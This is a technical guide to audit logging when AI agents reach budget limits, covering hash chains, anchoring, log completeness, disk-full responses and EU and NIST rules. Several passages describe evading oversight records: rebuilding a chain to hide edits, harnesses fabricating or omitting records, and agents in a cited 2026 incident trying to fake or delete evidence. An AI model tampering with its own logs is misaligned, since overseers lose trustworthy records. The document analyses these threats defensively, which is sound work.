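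The record of the stop is one entry in a longer log, and the order in which the orchestrator writes the log determines what survives a crash. For refund 131 and the stop, the entries could be:

| Time | Entry | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Friday 17:39:48 | Intent | Pay refund 131 under key 7f3a; $0.02 reserved |
| Friday 17:40:00 | Trigger | Lines 2 to 9 of the record above |
| Friday 17:41:48 | Outcome | No reply within 120 seconds; unknown |
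| Friday 17:42:14 | Stop | The full record above |
| Monday 08:10 | Outcome | The clerk finds that the service paid the refund on Friday |
| Monday 14:00 | Settlement | The call cost $0.01; the other $0.01 is released |
| Monday 14:30 | Extension | The finance lead raises the cap by $2.50, to $12.50 |

The orchestrator has to save the intent before it sends the request. If it then crashes at 17:39:50, the log ends with an intent that has no outcome, and whoever restarts the system knows to look up refund 131. If the orchestrator wrote only outcomes, the log would end at refund 130, with no sign that refund 131 might have been sent. The intent alone does not prove that the request was sent, because the orchestrator could have crashed just before sending it.

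The trigger needs its own entry for the same reason. Without one, a crash during the 134-second stop would leave a record that ended with no evidence that the run had reached a limit.

Settlement is a separate entry because the final cost can arrive days later. If the orchestrator overwrote the two-cent reservation with the actual cost, nobody could recalculate its Friday decision from the figures it had then. Later approvals should also be new entries. *Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) applies this rule in a design for checking agents' actions against signed permissions. A person who later approves a blocked action adds a signed record and leaves the original refusal in place. The system is still being built and has no test results.

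An early entry also shows that a check came before the action. A record written only after a payment cannot prove that anything could have stopped it. *Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a standard log format in which every record has a field showing whether it was made before, during or after the action. For systems that EU law classes as high-risk, the format requires one record before every action that changes something outside the agent and another afterwards. It lets other systems wait until a payment has happened before logging it.

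Sharif's format also covers crashes. When the agent resumes, the recorder has to add an error record that documents the gap. If a session never closes properly, the monitoring system should add a closing record marked as a failure.

The phase field is easy to get wrong. In Sharif's own example, a record marked as written before a sanctions check includes the check's duration, 145 milliseconds, which could not have been known until the check finished. In a record written before an action, the outcome "success" means only that the action had permission to proceed. Anyone counting successful payments therefore has to filter by phase to avoid counting permissions as payments.

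### Stop reason and task result

A run can reach a limit and still complete its task. If refund 131 had been the last one on the list, the clerk's lookup on Monday would show that the agent had paid everybody, even though the orchestrator stopped it because it had reached its spending limit. With a single status field, the operator would have to record either "success", which hides the fact that the limit was too low, or "limit reached", which could lead someone to run the task again.

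The stop reason is final at 17:40:00 on Friday, but the task result can change later, when a lookup shows whether an uncertain payment went through. Separate fields also let a later entry correct the result without changing the stop reason.

Microsoft's audit log for agents similarly has separate fields for the outcome of an action and the policy decision. In Sharif's format, the record that closes a session has a trigger, such as "task_complete", and an outcome. These two fields can record both facts, provided the operator decides whether "outcome" refers to the task or only to the closing of the session.

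### The IETF draft

Sharif's format is an Internet-Draft, a working document submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet. Anyone can submit one. The current revision dates from 19 August 2026 and expires on 19 February 2027. It is an individual's proposal, and the IETF has not adopted it. The refund agent's record would fit only in part:

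| Part of the refund record | Place in Sharif's format |
|---|---|
| Time, run, agent and software version | Mandatory fields |
| Parent agent | A delegation record in the parent's session |
| Responsible person | A field only for people who intervene |
| Policy version | An optional policy reference |
| Refused call | Outcome "denied", with a custom reason code |
| Limit and measured use | No field of their own |
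| Refund 131 | Outcome "timeout" |
| Settlement | No field of its own |

The draft lists nine reasons for denying an action, including a revoked identity and a replayed request, but not an exhausted budget. It allows custom codes and gives "ACME_LIMIT_EXCEEDED" as an example. An operator can also put extra fields in the part of the record that describes the action, and other software should preserve them. But different operators will probably choose different names, so an investigator would have to interpret each log separately.

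The draft's format has an optional field for the estimated cost of the action. In the draft's example, this field contains £500, the amount of a bank transfer. If operators followed that example, the field's total would mix customers' money with the agent's running costs, and these usually have separate limits.

Other work at the IETF is at an earlier stage. A second individual draft on the IETF's site proposes an architecture for linking a user's intent, the delegation to an agent, the authorization and the execution. The IETF's *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, which describes a proposed meeting, lists a data model for audit records among the things still needed.

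### OpenTelemetry

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that standardises how programs report what they are doing. Its conventions for generative AI give common names to model calls, token counts and agent steps. They are further along than Sharif's draft but not stable either. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development". Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved this work to a separate repository in June 2026, and that the repository had no official release by 21 August.

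The conventions help with the measured-use line. Recent versions added fields for cached tokens and reasoning tokens, according to a list of changes by the database company Greptime (2026). An orchestrator that reports these separately is less likely to leave cached input out of its totals, an error described earlier.

OpenTelemetry's conventions offer less for recording the limit itself. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes a field for the maximum number of output tokens in a request, but this caps one reply, not a whole run. The "finish_reason" in OpenTelemetry's message format also applies to a single reply. An operator should plan to add custom fields for the run's limit, the amount used when the limit was triggered, and the reason the run stopped, and check whether later versions provide standard ones.

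Field names can also differ between programs that both follow the conventions. Version 1.37 replaced the field "gen_ai.system" with "gen_ai.provider.name", but OpenTelemetry asks older software to keep its existing names by default. Each record should therefore include the version of the conventions it follows. Bilal and colleagues note that operators commonly keep only a sample of their traces. A sample may omit the run that someone later disputes, so the record of a limit breach has to be exempt from sampling.

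### How much of the prompt to keep

None of the thirteen lines contains a prompt, so an investigator can learn what stopped the run without reading any customer's messages. The full text helps explain why the agent used so much. It may show that an attacker planted instructions in a document, or that the agent misunderstood an error message.

Keeping all of it takes a lot of storage and intrudes on privacy. The earlier hundred-step run sent 7.6 million tokens, or roughly 30 megabytes of text if the log stores every request in full. A hundred records of 2,000 bytes, the top of Sharif's estimate, take up 0.2 megabytes. An older version of OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI operations* cites privacy and data size as reasons to let operators turn off prompt capture. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events*, events omit messages and instructions unless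 the operator opts in.

For a limit breach, the orchestrator's counters are better evidence than the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler and colleagues exclude the reasoning from the record because it varies between models, it raises privacy concerns, and the provider's contract may forbid customers to log it. OWASP allows it but warns that stated reasoning is model output and may not match what happened inside the model.

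A digest is a short value computed from a text, and any change to the text gives a different digest. Sharif's format forbids raw inputs and outputs in the log and stores their digests instead. If the operator keeps the originals elsewhere, an investigator can check them against the digests. Without the originals, the investigator can tell that some text existed but not what it contained.

Digests can still help explain a breach. Sixty calls to the same tool with the same digest are almost certainly a loop, and the investigator can see this without reading any of them. This method misses loops in which a small detail, such as a timestamp, changes each time.

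An outsider can sometimes work out the contents of a plain digest by guessing, although Sharif writes that a digest "cannot be reversed". If a refund is under $1,000, someone who knows the customer and the order and lacks only the amount has 99,999 amounts to try, which takes a computer less than a second. A keyed digest, which mixes a secret key into the calculation, prevents this as long as the key stays secret. If the operator uses one key for the whole run, repeated calls still produce equal digests.

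**Redaction.** The orchestrator can also remove sensitive values before it writes the record, for example by keeping only the last four digits of a card number. It should mark each removal so that readers do not mistake a redacted field for an empty one. Redacting a record after it is written is harder because this changes the record's digest. In a hash chain, the next record still contains the old digest, so the change looks like tampering.

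**Erasure by destroying keys** The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. To allow this, Sharif proposes replacing a record's content with a "tombstone" that keeps the record's identifier, its time and the digest of the original. This would also remove any limits and costs the operator had stored there.

It seems better to keep the customer's details separate from the accounting data. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) encrypts the message content in its log, and an erasure request clears that content but leaves the rows and the chain intact. Bindschaedler and colleagues store the sensitive content apart from the log and encrypt each event with its own key, so the operator can give an auditor the keys to three events out of a thousand. Destroying a key makes every copy of that event's content unreadable, including those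 in backups.

This works only if nobody can recreate the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues compute each event's key from a key for its batch, so they point out that deleting the event's key is not enough. But they also compute the batch key from a single master secret, so anyone who still has that secret can recreate both keys, and destroying it would erase every event in the log. An operator who expects erasure requests should give each event an independent random key and store the keys separately, with a backup retention period short enough that deleted keys disappear from the backups too.

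Even then, the remaining data may identify someone. "Refund 131" contains no name, but the payment service can link it to a customer. Bindschaedler and colleagues therefore present key destruction as a practical mechanism and do not claim that it satisfies the GDPR. Whether it does may depend on the jurisdiction and on how easily the remaining data can be linked to a person.

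## Can the audit record be trusted, and what if it cannot be written?

The refund agent's thirteen-line record has the fields an investigator needs, but the operator's software wrote it and the operator stores it. Someone could have changed it since Friday. The orchestrator could also have left something out, or failed to save the record because the disk was full. The usual safeguard is a hash chain, in which each record contains a digest of the one before, but it only helps detect changes made after a record is written.

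### A chain of three records

Here are three entries from Friday's log, with invented digests shortened to four characters:

| Record | Previous digest | Content | Own digest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Intent: pay refund 131 | 3fa1 |
| 2 | 3fa1 | Trigger: settled $8.90, in flight $0.60, next call $0.20 | 9c07 |
| 3 | 9c07 | Stop: refund 131 unknown | b25e |

Kodathala computes each record's digest from the previous digest, the record's sequence number and its content, which the software always writes out in the same form. If h is the digest function and c₂ is the second record's content, then the second record's digest is h(3fa1, 2, c₂) = 9c07.

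Suppose someone later changes $8.90 to $7.90 in record 2. The three amounts then total $8.70, so the orchestrator appears to have refused a call it should have allowed. An auditor recomputes the digest of record 2 and gets 51d8, which doesn't match the stored 9c07. If the editor has also replaced the stored digest with 51d8, the mismatch moves to record 3, which still contains 9c07 as its previous digest.

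### Rebuilding the whole chain

An editor who controls the whole log can hide a change by updating the records after it. They put 51d8 into record 3, recompute that record's digest as e7c3, and store it. Every link now matches, so the auditor finds nothing wrong. A computer can rebuild a chain of 50,000 records in a few seconds. Signatures don't prevent this if the editor also holds the signing key.

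An outside copy of the latest digest does expose the change. If the operator sent b25e to the shop's external auditor on Friday evening, the auditor can recompute the chain up to record 3, get e7c3 instead of b25e, and know that someone has altered the log, even without having seen the log on Friday. But the copy protects only what the log contained when the operator sent the digest. If someone changed record 2 at 17:45 and the operator sent the digest at 18:00, the auditor would receive the digest of the altered log.

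The last record in a chain is the least protected, because no later record contains its digest. Bindschaedler and colleagues edited and deleted records at ten positions in a log of 10,000. The chain alone exposed nine of the ten edits and nine of the ten deletions, missing only those made to the last record. When a run has just reached its limit, the last record is often the record of the stop. The orchestrator should therefore send out the latest digest as soon as it writes that record, rather than at the end of the day.

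Agents, as well as people, may edit the record. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (Brömme, 2026) cites an investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The investigators documented agents trying to fake, edit or delete evidence in transcripts. An agent that can write to its own log may also be able to rebuild the chain, so it must have no access to the log or any signing key.

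### What an outside copy costs

Bindschaedler and colleagues built Agent Flight Recorder, which chains an agent's records, groups them into batches and publishes one digest per batch on a blockchain, a public ledger kept by many independent computers. This is called anchoring. With batches of 100, the full system took a median of 47.6 microseconds and used 512 bytes per record, compared with 20.3 microseconds and 272 bytes for plain logging. The paper's summary says the system "adds" about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes, but its table gives these as totals, so the system actually adds about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes.

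Either figure is negligible next to a model call that takes seconds. About one record in a hundred took far longer, up to roughly 30 milliseconds, because the software had to close a batch and sign the transaction. These times exclude sending the transaction over the network.

The fees depend on the size of the batches. The researchers measured the computation on a test network and multiplied it by assumed prices. For 100,000 records at one per second, they projected:

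| Records per batch | Longest wait before anchoring | Fee on Ethereum | Fee on a cheaper network built on Ethereum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

An anchor on the cheaper network therefore costs about a quarter of a cent, so an operator could afford a separate one for every limit breach. On Ethereum itself, an anchor would cost $6.89, over two-thirds of the refund agent's budget.

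### Blockchain or trusted timestamp

A trusted timestamp is cheaper and simpler. The operator sends a digest to a timestamping authority, which signs it together with the time. Brömme explains that an anchor proves a record existed in a particular form by a certain time, but not who wrote it or whether it is true. A timestamp has the same limits.

With a blockchain, anyone who has the record and its proof can check it, even if the two sides of a dispute never agreed on an authority to trust. A blockchain also exposes an operator who keeps two versions of a log, one for the customer and one for the regulator. A timestamping authority would not catch this, because each version can be a valid chain and the authority would sign both. In Flight Recorder, each batch has a number on the public ledger and only the first digest published for that number counts, so a second version fails the comparison.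 Flight Recorder tested ten such forks and detected all ten with anchoring and none without it.

They didn't test a timestamping authority, so this comparison rests on reasoning rather than measurement. Even with a blockchain, the verifier must first learn from the operator which account publishes the anchors and get access to the records. For a company with one external auditor, a timestamp or a digest sent directly to that auditor seems enough. A blockchain makes more sense when two companies' agents work together and neither company accepts the other's choice of authority.

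### A valid log can still be incomplete

A log has integrity if nobody has changed its entries, and it is complete if it contains every event it should. Hash chains, signatures and anchors protect integrity, but people often take them as evidence of completeness too.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, uses a constructed example to show that a signed and chained log can be incomplete. A firm claims that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm in March. The agent's log passes every check and contains three such emails, but the mail gateway's log contains four.

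The proof compares two possible histories. In one, the agent sends emails a and b, both with approval. In the other, it also sends email c without approval and leaves it out of the log. The log has the same entries, digests and signatures in both histories, and so does any outside copy of the latest digest. A method that reads only this log must therefore give the same answer in both cases. "The claim is true" would be wrong in the second history and "the claim is false" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe answer is that the claim can't be decided from the log. More cryptography doesn't help, because it protects only what is in the log, and email c was never entered.

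The proof assumes that the firm may omit actions from its record but never invents them, and that independent parties accurately record whatever passes through their systems. Under these assumptions, refuting a claim is easier than confirming it. If the firm claims that every email was approved, one unapproved email refutes the claim, provided the log of approvals is complete. To confirm the claim, the auditor needs an independent record that would have shown any email the agent left out of its own log.

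Even the gateway's log doesn't show who sent the fourth email. It came from the agent's account, but a person may have used the same account. Zhao therefore leaves the sender undecided until another record shows who it was.

The same problem arises if the refund agent's operator claims that the agent paid nothing after Friday's stop. The agent's log can't establish this, however well the operator has protected it, so the operator needs the payment service's list. That list is enough if the agent has an access key that nobody else uses and no other way to pay. Giving each agent its own key takes little effort and makes the list much better evidence.

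### The test with 28 false records

Zhao cites an experiment by Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) that shows the difference in practice. In *Hearsay*, they added a hash chain to the records of aider, a coding agent, and made its harness write false records as it ran. The harness left out the model's reply in 14 runs and added a sentence the model had never written in another 14. The chain verified in all 28 runs, even though a log kept outside the harness exposed the false records each time.

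The chain was certain to fail, since the harness computed the digests from whatever it wrote. But operators do rely on such records. Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework's own software. This finding came from a language model's review of the source code, and a second model from another company gave the same result for all 16.

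The outside log records activity at two points that the harness can't avoid. A proxy records everything that passes between the harness and the model, and other software records every program started and every file changed. The researchers compare this log with the harness's own record. Anything that appears only in the outside log was omitted from the harness's record, and anything that appears only in the harness's record was fabricated or altered.

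It is easy to find falsehoods you planted yourself, so the researchers also ran a harder test. They fixed the comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs with GPT-5.5, then altered copies of 66 of the records. The comparison exposed 64 of the alterations. The check for fabrications raised no false alarms on the 84 unaltered records.

The outside log also revealed omissions that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding agent, left tool requests out of its record in 19 of 28 runs. When the model requested several tools in one reply, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model to request only one, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Providers normally bill for a reply even if the harness rejects it, so a cost total calculated from such a record would be too low.

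Careful reading cannot replace a second log. Twenty people read records from an earlier set of runs, with three people reading each copy. By majority vote, they flagged 37% of the altered copies and 10% of the unaltered ones.

The outside log also has gaps. If the harness gives the model the same false information that it records, the log of model traffic will contain that false information too. The researchers tested this by changing failed software test results to passes before the model saw them. The log of running programs still exposed all 11 cases because it recorded each test program's own success or failure code.

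After a limit breach, the model traffic has a more awkward gap because the run's last tool result never goes back to the model. During a bounded stop, the orchestrator withholds every result that arrives late. If one of them is the reply about refund 131, only a log of traffic with the payment service would contain an independent copy.

Dai and colleagues also assume that whoever runs the outside log is honest. An operator who controls both logs could rewrite both. To check the outside log, the researchers retrieved the model provider's copies of all 708 calls from the GPT-5.5 runs, and every one matched exactly. For the refund agent, the model provider and the payment service already keep separate records, and the agent's operator should find out how long each keeps them.

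### Records lost in ordinary use

Software can also lose records by accident. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) presents a system that checks an agent's actions before they run and logs each decision. When two programs wrote to the log at once, 9.66% of records disappeared without any error. The loss rose to 21.93% with four programs and 31.32% with eight. Twelve lines also had part of their text missing or mixed up.

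The same kind of race lets two sub-agents spend the same balance. In Jing's main benchmark, where actions ran one at a time, the log was 100% complete. If eight refund agents share a log like this, almost a third of the records could go missing, including the intents that a restarted orchestrator uses to determine which payments to look up.

A hash chain can break without any tampering if two writers read the same latest digest and both attach a record to it. Flight Recorder avoids this by passing all its records through a single writer.

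Jing stopped the losses with a lock that lets only one program write at a time. Each record goes out in a single write, and the program waits until the operating system has put it on disk. With these changes, Jing found no losses with up to eight writers in five repetitions of each test, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The delay is worthwhile for a payment, which has to wait for its intent to be saved anyway. These figures come from one program on one Windows computer, so they show that the fault can be severe but not how often other systems have it.

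Reading a log can also hide losses. Jing's software silently skipped any line it couldn't interpret, so a damaged record looked like one that had never existed. Counting and reporting the damaged lines fixes this. If the orchestrator numbers each record before trying to write it, a gap in the numbers also shows that a record is missing.

### The log has a limit too

At the sizes given earlier, 10 gigabytes of disk space would hold the logs of about 50,000 hundred-step runs if the orchestrator saves only short records, but only about 330 if it saves every request in full. An agent in a loop fills the disk faster than one working normally, so the disk is most likely to fill when an agent is malfunctioning and the record matters most.

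Lookups also slow down as the log grows. In Jing's system, finding a recent approval in a 50,000-line log took 164 milliseconds because the software read the file from the beginning. Reading backwards cut this to under a millisecond. Jing estimates that a system making a few hundred decisions a day reaches 50,000 lines within a month or two.

NIST covers logging failures in AU-5, a control in the same catalogue as AU-3. The copy in CSF Tools' *AU-5* says that when logging fails, the organisation must alert named people within a set time and then take further action it chooses. Failures include software errors, hardware errors and a full log. Suggested actions include overwriting the oldest records, shutting down the system, and stopping the production of records.

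Shutting down prevents the system from acting without a record, while the other two options let it continue and lose evidence. Tarleton State University's *AU-5* permits either overwriting or an automatic shutdown, so an operator can comply with it and still have no record of the breach. If the refund agent's log overwrote its oldest records over the weekend, Friday's intent to pay refund 131 might be the first record lost.

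Two optional additions are more specific. AU-5(1), as reproduced in Cloudaware's *AU-5(1) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*, requires a warning when the log reaches a chosen percentage of its capacity, which is a soft limit on log space. AU-5(4), according to Cloudaware's *AU-5(4) Response to Audit Logging Process Failures*, calls for a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or a reduced mode of operation unless the system can log somewhere else.

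Linux has an audit service called auditd that offers a similar choice. An administrator can set one response for when space runs low, another for when it is nearly gone, and others for a full disk or a write error. The main options, as the manual pages at man.cx and Debian describe them for low space, are:

| Setting | What auditd does | Can the machine keep working? |
|---|---|---|
| ignore | Nothing | Yes |
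| syslog or email | Sends a warning | Yes |
| rotate | Starts a new log file and deletes the oldest | Yes |
| suspend | Stops writing records | Yes, unrecorded |
| single | Puts the machine in single-user mode, for repairs | Only for an administrator |
| halt | Shuts the machine down | No |

The "suspend" action is easy to misread because it stops the logging while the machine keeps running. ATO Pathways' *Configure auditd space_left Action on Low Disk Space* lists it as the default when space runs low and recommends sending an email instead. Defaults can differ between versions, so an operator should check the setting on the machine that runs the agents.

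Windows has a security setting, off by default, that halts the computer immediately if it can't write to its security log. After such a halt, only an administrator can log on until someone has dealt with the full log and reset the setting.

### Should the agent stop when its record cannot be written?

Security guides for computers in general disagree on whether a system should keep running when it runs out of space for audit logs. Tenable's *4.1.2.3 Ensure system is disabled when audit logs are full* argues that in high-security settings the record matters more than keeping the system available. Datadog's *Configure auditd admin_space_left Action on Low Disk Space* notes that for some systems, staying available matters more than logging every action.

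The case for stopping is stronger for agents than for most software. An agent chooses its own actions, so nobody can reconstruct them afterwards from the program code. The record also prevents new harm, because a restarted orchestrator needs the saved intents to avoid making the same payment twice. If agents carry on without a log, an attacker can act unobserved by filling the disk first.

But if agents always stop, the same attacker can shut down every agent that shares the disk. Disks also often fill up for harmless reasons, and stopping can do harm, as with the half-changed network described earlier. Some work leaves little to reconstruct. If the invoice agent looks up an order without recording the lookup, another run can repeat it.

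### Reserved log space and a partial stop

The operator can avoid most of this conflict by keeping some log space back from ordinary work, just as the wind-down reserve keeps back money. Suppose the refund agent has three calls in flight when it stops. The orchestrator may then need to write:

| Records | Number |
|---|---|
| Trigger and stop | 2 |
| Outcome and settlement for each of three calls in flight | 6 |
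| Intent, outcome and settlement for each of seven clean-up calls | 21 |
| A later correction for refund 131 | 1 |
| Total | 30 |

At 2,000 bytes each, these take up 60 kilobytes, so even a thousand runs stopping at once would need only 60 megabytes. Before each new action, the orchestrator checks that its records will fit without using the reserve, and sets the space aside in the same step so that two agents can't claim it. If the records won't fit, the agent begins an orderly stop while the orchestrator can still record it. A warning well before that point gives staff time to free some space, but it has to reach them by a route that doesn't depend on the disk that is filling up.

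Reserved space doesn't help if the disk breaks or the orchestrator loses permission to write to it. In that case the orchestrator should switch to a second log on another machine. If that fails too, it should stop the actions with consequences and allow the rest for a short, fixed time:

| Action | Response when no log works |
|---|---|
| Pay a refund or send an email | Refuse |
| Look up an order by ordinary software | Allow briefly, keeping the record in memory |
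| Make a new call to the model | Refuse, because the orchestrator can't save the reservation |
| Finish a half-made change from the approved clean-up list | Allow, and tell a person at once by another route |

Calls to the model, in the third row, are easy to overlook because they change nothing outside the system. But they cost money, and after a crash the orchestrator would have no record of the spending. Calls already covered by a saved wind-down reserve are safer, because the restarted orchestrator can count the whole reserve as spent. Some lookups, such as those that open medical records, should also be refused because the operator may have to account for every access.

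This partial stop fits AU-5(4), which allows a reduced mode of operation. It works only if the operator has sorted the agent's tools into these groups beforehand. An attacker may still look for a harmful action in the permitted group, so an operator who is unsure about a tool should treat it as consequential.

Losing the outside copy is less serious than losing the log. In Flight Recorder, if the blockchain is unavailable, the agent carries on and the records stay unanchored until it returns. That is reasonable for a few minutes while the local log still works. But an operator who wants to alter the log could delay anchoring on purpose, so the outside party should notice when an expected digest does not arrive.

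Operators should test this by filling a disk and blocking writes on a test system. Jing tested an unwritable log, along with other faults such as missing and damaged policy files, and the system failed closed in 87.5% of the tests. The tests can also break. After a software change, one of Jing's simulated faults silently stopped having any effect, and the measured rate fell to 81.2% although the system's safety had not changed.

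## What do laws and standards require?

Much of what a careful operator does when an agent reaches a resource limit is voluntary. The European Union has binding rules on logging and stopping, but they apply only to certain uses of AI, and none refers to a budget. In the United States, NIST's security controls bind federal agencies, which have to fill in many of the details themselves. OWASP's guidance comes closest to the subject, but nobody has to follow it unless a contract or company policy requires it.

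### Which agents the EU AI Act covers

The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) imposes duties on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. A deployer uses a system in its work. A company that builds an agent for its own staff is usually both.

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. Its rules on logging, halting and robustness apply to two groups of high-risk systems. The first group is systems for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and border control. The second is systems covered by the product laws listed in Annex I, such as those on machinery and medical devices. A system belongs to this second group if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the relevant law requires an outside body to assess that product.

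The refund and invoice agents probably belong to neither group, so these rules would not apply to them. An agent that ranks job applicants is high-risk. A company can also bring an ordinary agent under the rules by changing its use. If the company buys a general office assistant and uses it to rank applicants, Article 25 gives the company the provider's duties.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, narrows what counts as a safety function. A system has one only if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for convenience, automation or efficiency do not have one, even inside a regulated product. An agent that schedules a machine's maintenance only to save money therefore has no safety function, although it runs on the machine.

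The amendment also postpones the high-risk duties, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. An annotated copy of *Article 12* gives the new dates:

| Group | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Annex I products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the amendment took effect on 27 July. Zhao still gave the same two dates in September. The Commission can still limit the duties for some Annex I products where a product law already gives equal protection.

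Once the duties apply, breaking them can cost a large company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Until then, an operator can treat them as design requirements for a system that will still be in use in December 2027.

### Does a budget stop have to be in the log?

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" over their lifetime. The logs must cover events relevant to identifying risks and substantial modifications, to how the provider monitors the system after release, and to how the deployer monitors it during use. "Risk" here means a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

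Only systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features have a list of minimum log contents. Their logs must record the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who verified the result, but they don't have to record why a run ended.

We therefore have to infer whether a budget stop is a relevant event. Suppose a hiring agent has 100 applications to read and runs out of money after 60. If the employer's software then rejects the other 40, the stop has affected those people's chances of a job for reasons unrelated to their applications. Article 12 almost certainly covers that stop.

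If the agent instead reads all 100 and goes 16,000 tokens over its budget, the first purpose hardly applies, because the only harm is a higher bill for the employer. The third purpose is broader, and a deployer that monitors an agent would reasonably want to know about repeated overruns. Logging every limit breach seems prudent for a provider, but the article is a weak basis for demanding particular fields, such as the size of a refused call.

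Zhao similarly points out that Article 12 requires the ability to record events but does not specify which records would settle a given claim. A log could meet this requirement and still do little to help an investigator determine whether the orchestrator or the agent caused a stop.

### A stop button and a safe state

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. As far as appropriate and proportionate, these people must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state".

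This is a duty to let a person stop the system. It does not require the system to stop by itself at a limit, and an automatic limit does not replace the stop button. The Act also does not define a safe state, so the provider has to define one for each use.

For example, a recruiter might press stop after the hiring agent has queued 30 rejection emails and 12 have gone out. If the orchestrator kills only the agent, a separate mail program may send the other 18 an hour later. That would be hard to call a halt in a safe state. A bounded stop would hold the 18 emails, leave the undecided applications open and give the recruiter a list of each. This is a reasonable way to meet Article 14, though the Act does not prescribe it.

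Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. This bias could affect a person deciding whether to give a stopped agent more money, which is another reason to base the request on the orchestrator's records.

Article 26 also requires deployers to inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and to suspend use of the system, if they have reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk. Suspension applies to the whole system, whereas a budget stop usually ends one run. A single run that ends early would seldom justify suspension, but a pattern of applications left unread might.

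### Fail-safe plans and attacks

Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from their interaction with people or other systems. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, which may include backup or fail-safe plans. The word "may" makes these plans optional, so Article 15 does not by itself require a wind-down reserve, though a reserve is good evidence of such a plan.

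The same article requires the system to be resilient against outsiders who exploit a weakness to change how it performs. An attacker arguably does this by hiding an enormous text in one job application so that the agent runs out of money before it reads the others. Caps on result size and on spending per application would then help the provider comply, though the article mentions neither.

The 2026 amendment repeats an existing rule that a high-risk system counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 if it meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on products with digital elements. This applies only to the extent that the system's declaration of conformity covers that part. The rule does not cover the part of Article 15 on errors and faults, so a provider still has to deal with ordinary retry loops separately.

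### How long to keep the logs

Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatically generated logs that they control. They must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose and is at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. If the hiring agent reaches a limit on 3 January 2028, the employer must keep the log until at least 3 July. If rejected applicants have a year to bring a claim, six months would probably be too short.

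Article 12 sets no retention period, although OWASP cites it as an example of a rule that expects records to be kept for several years. The article requires only that the system be able to record events throughout its lifetime. An operator should take the minimum retention period from Articles 19 and 26, then decide whether the system's purpose calls for a longer one.

These articles also affect what to do when the disk is full. NIST's control AU-5 allows an organisation to overwrite its oldest records, but for a high-risk system in the EU, overwriting records less than six months old could break the law. OWASP recommends forensic holds, which suspend the normal deletion of logs during an investigation, but a hold must start before the records are deleted.

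### Standards under the Act

The Act leaves much of the technical detail to standards. If a provider follows a European harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal, the authorities presume that the system meets the requirements the standard covers. The provider may use another method but then has to show that it works.

ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on logging by AI systems, was available as a draft in 2025. In September 2026, Zhao still listed logging among the subjects on which standards bodies were drafting guidance. Publication by ISO would not by itself create the legal presumption. Before relying on the standard, an operator should therefore check its status and the Official Journal.

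Published ISO standards are more general. OWASP considers that ISO/IEC 42001, on managing AI within an organisation, covers monitoring fully but only in general terms. ISO 27002 has controls for logging and monitoring, but OWASP notes that they give no details of AI-specific attacks. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a company's statement that it follows ISO 27002 is therefore weak evidence that a particular agent stops at its limit.

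### NIST's controls for failure and resources

NIST's catalogue SP 800-53 applies to US federal agencies, and contracts can extend it to their suppliers. Other organisations may adopt it voluntarily. Three of its controls bear on limits. Each has blanks that the organisation must fill in, and the operator of the refund agent could complete them like this:

| Control | What the organisation specifies | Possible entry for the refund agent |
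|---|---|---|
| SC-24, fail in known state | Types of failure, the state that follows and the information to preserve | If the orchestrator crashes, accept no new calls; preserve the ledger, open payments and idempotency keys |
| SI-17, fail-safe procedures | Failure conditions and the procedure for each | If the payment service stops answering, inform the refunds clerk and look up each payment before any retry |
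| SC-6, resource availability | Resources to protect, and protection by priority, quota or another method | A quota of $10 in running costs for each run |

SC-24 describes a defined failure, in which the system ends in a state chosen in advance and preserves what a restart will need. Reaching a budget is not obviously a failure in NIST's sense, because the orchestrator may be working correctly when it refuses a call. But SC-24 lets the organisation choose which types of failure it covers, so an operator who wants it to cover budget stops should list them explicitly.

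Two operators could comply with SI-17 in opposite ways. NIST's example procedures include doing nothing, shutting down processes, restarting the system and contacting someone. If the refund agent is restarted before anyone has checked refund 131, it could pay the customer twice. SI-17 requires a procedure, but the operator has to make sure it is a good one.

SC-6 is the closest of the three to a budget, because a quota stops one process from taking more than its share. Its purpose is to keep resources available to others. It does not specify what happens to a process that reaches its quota, or to any payment that process has in progress.

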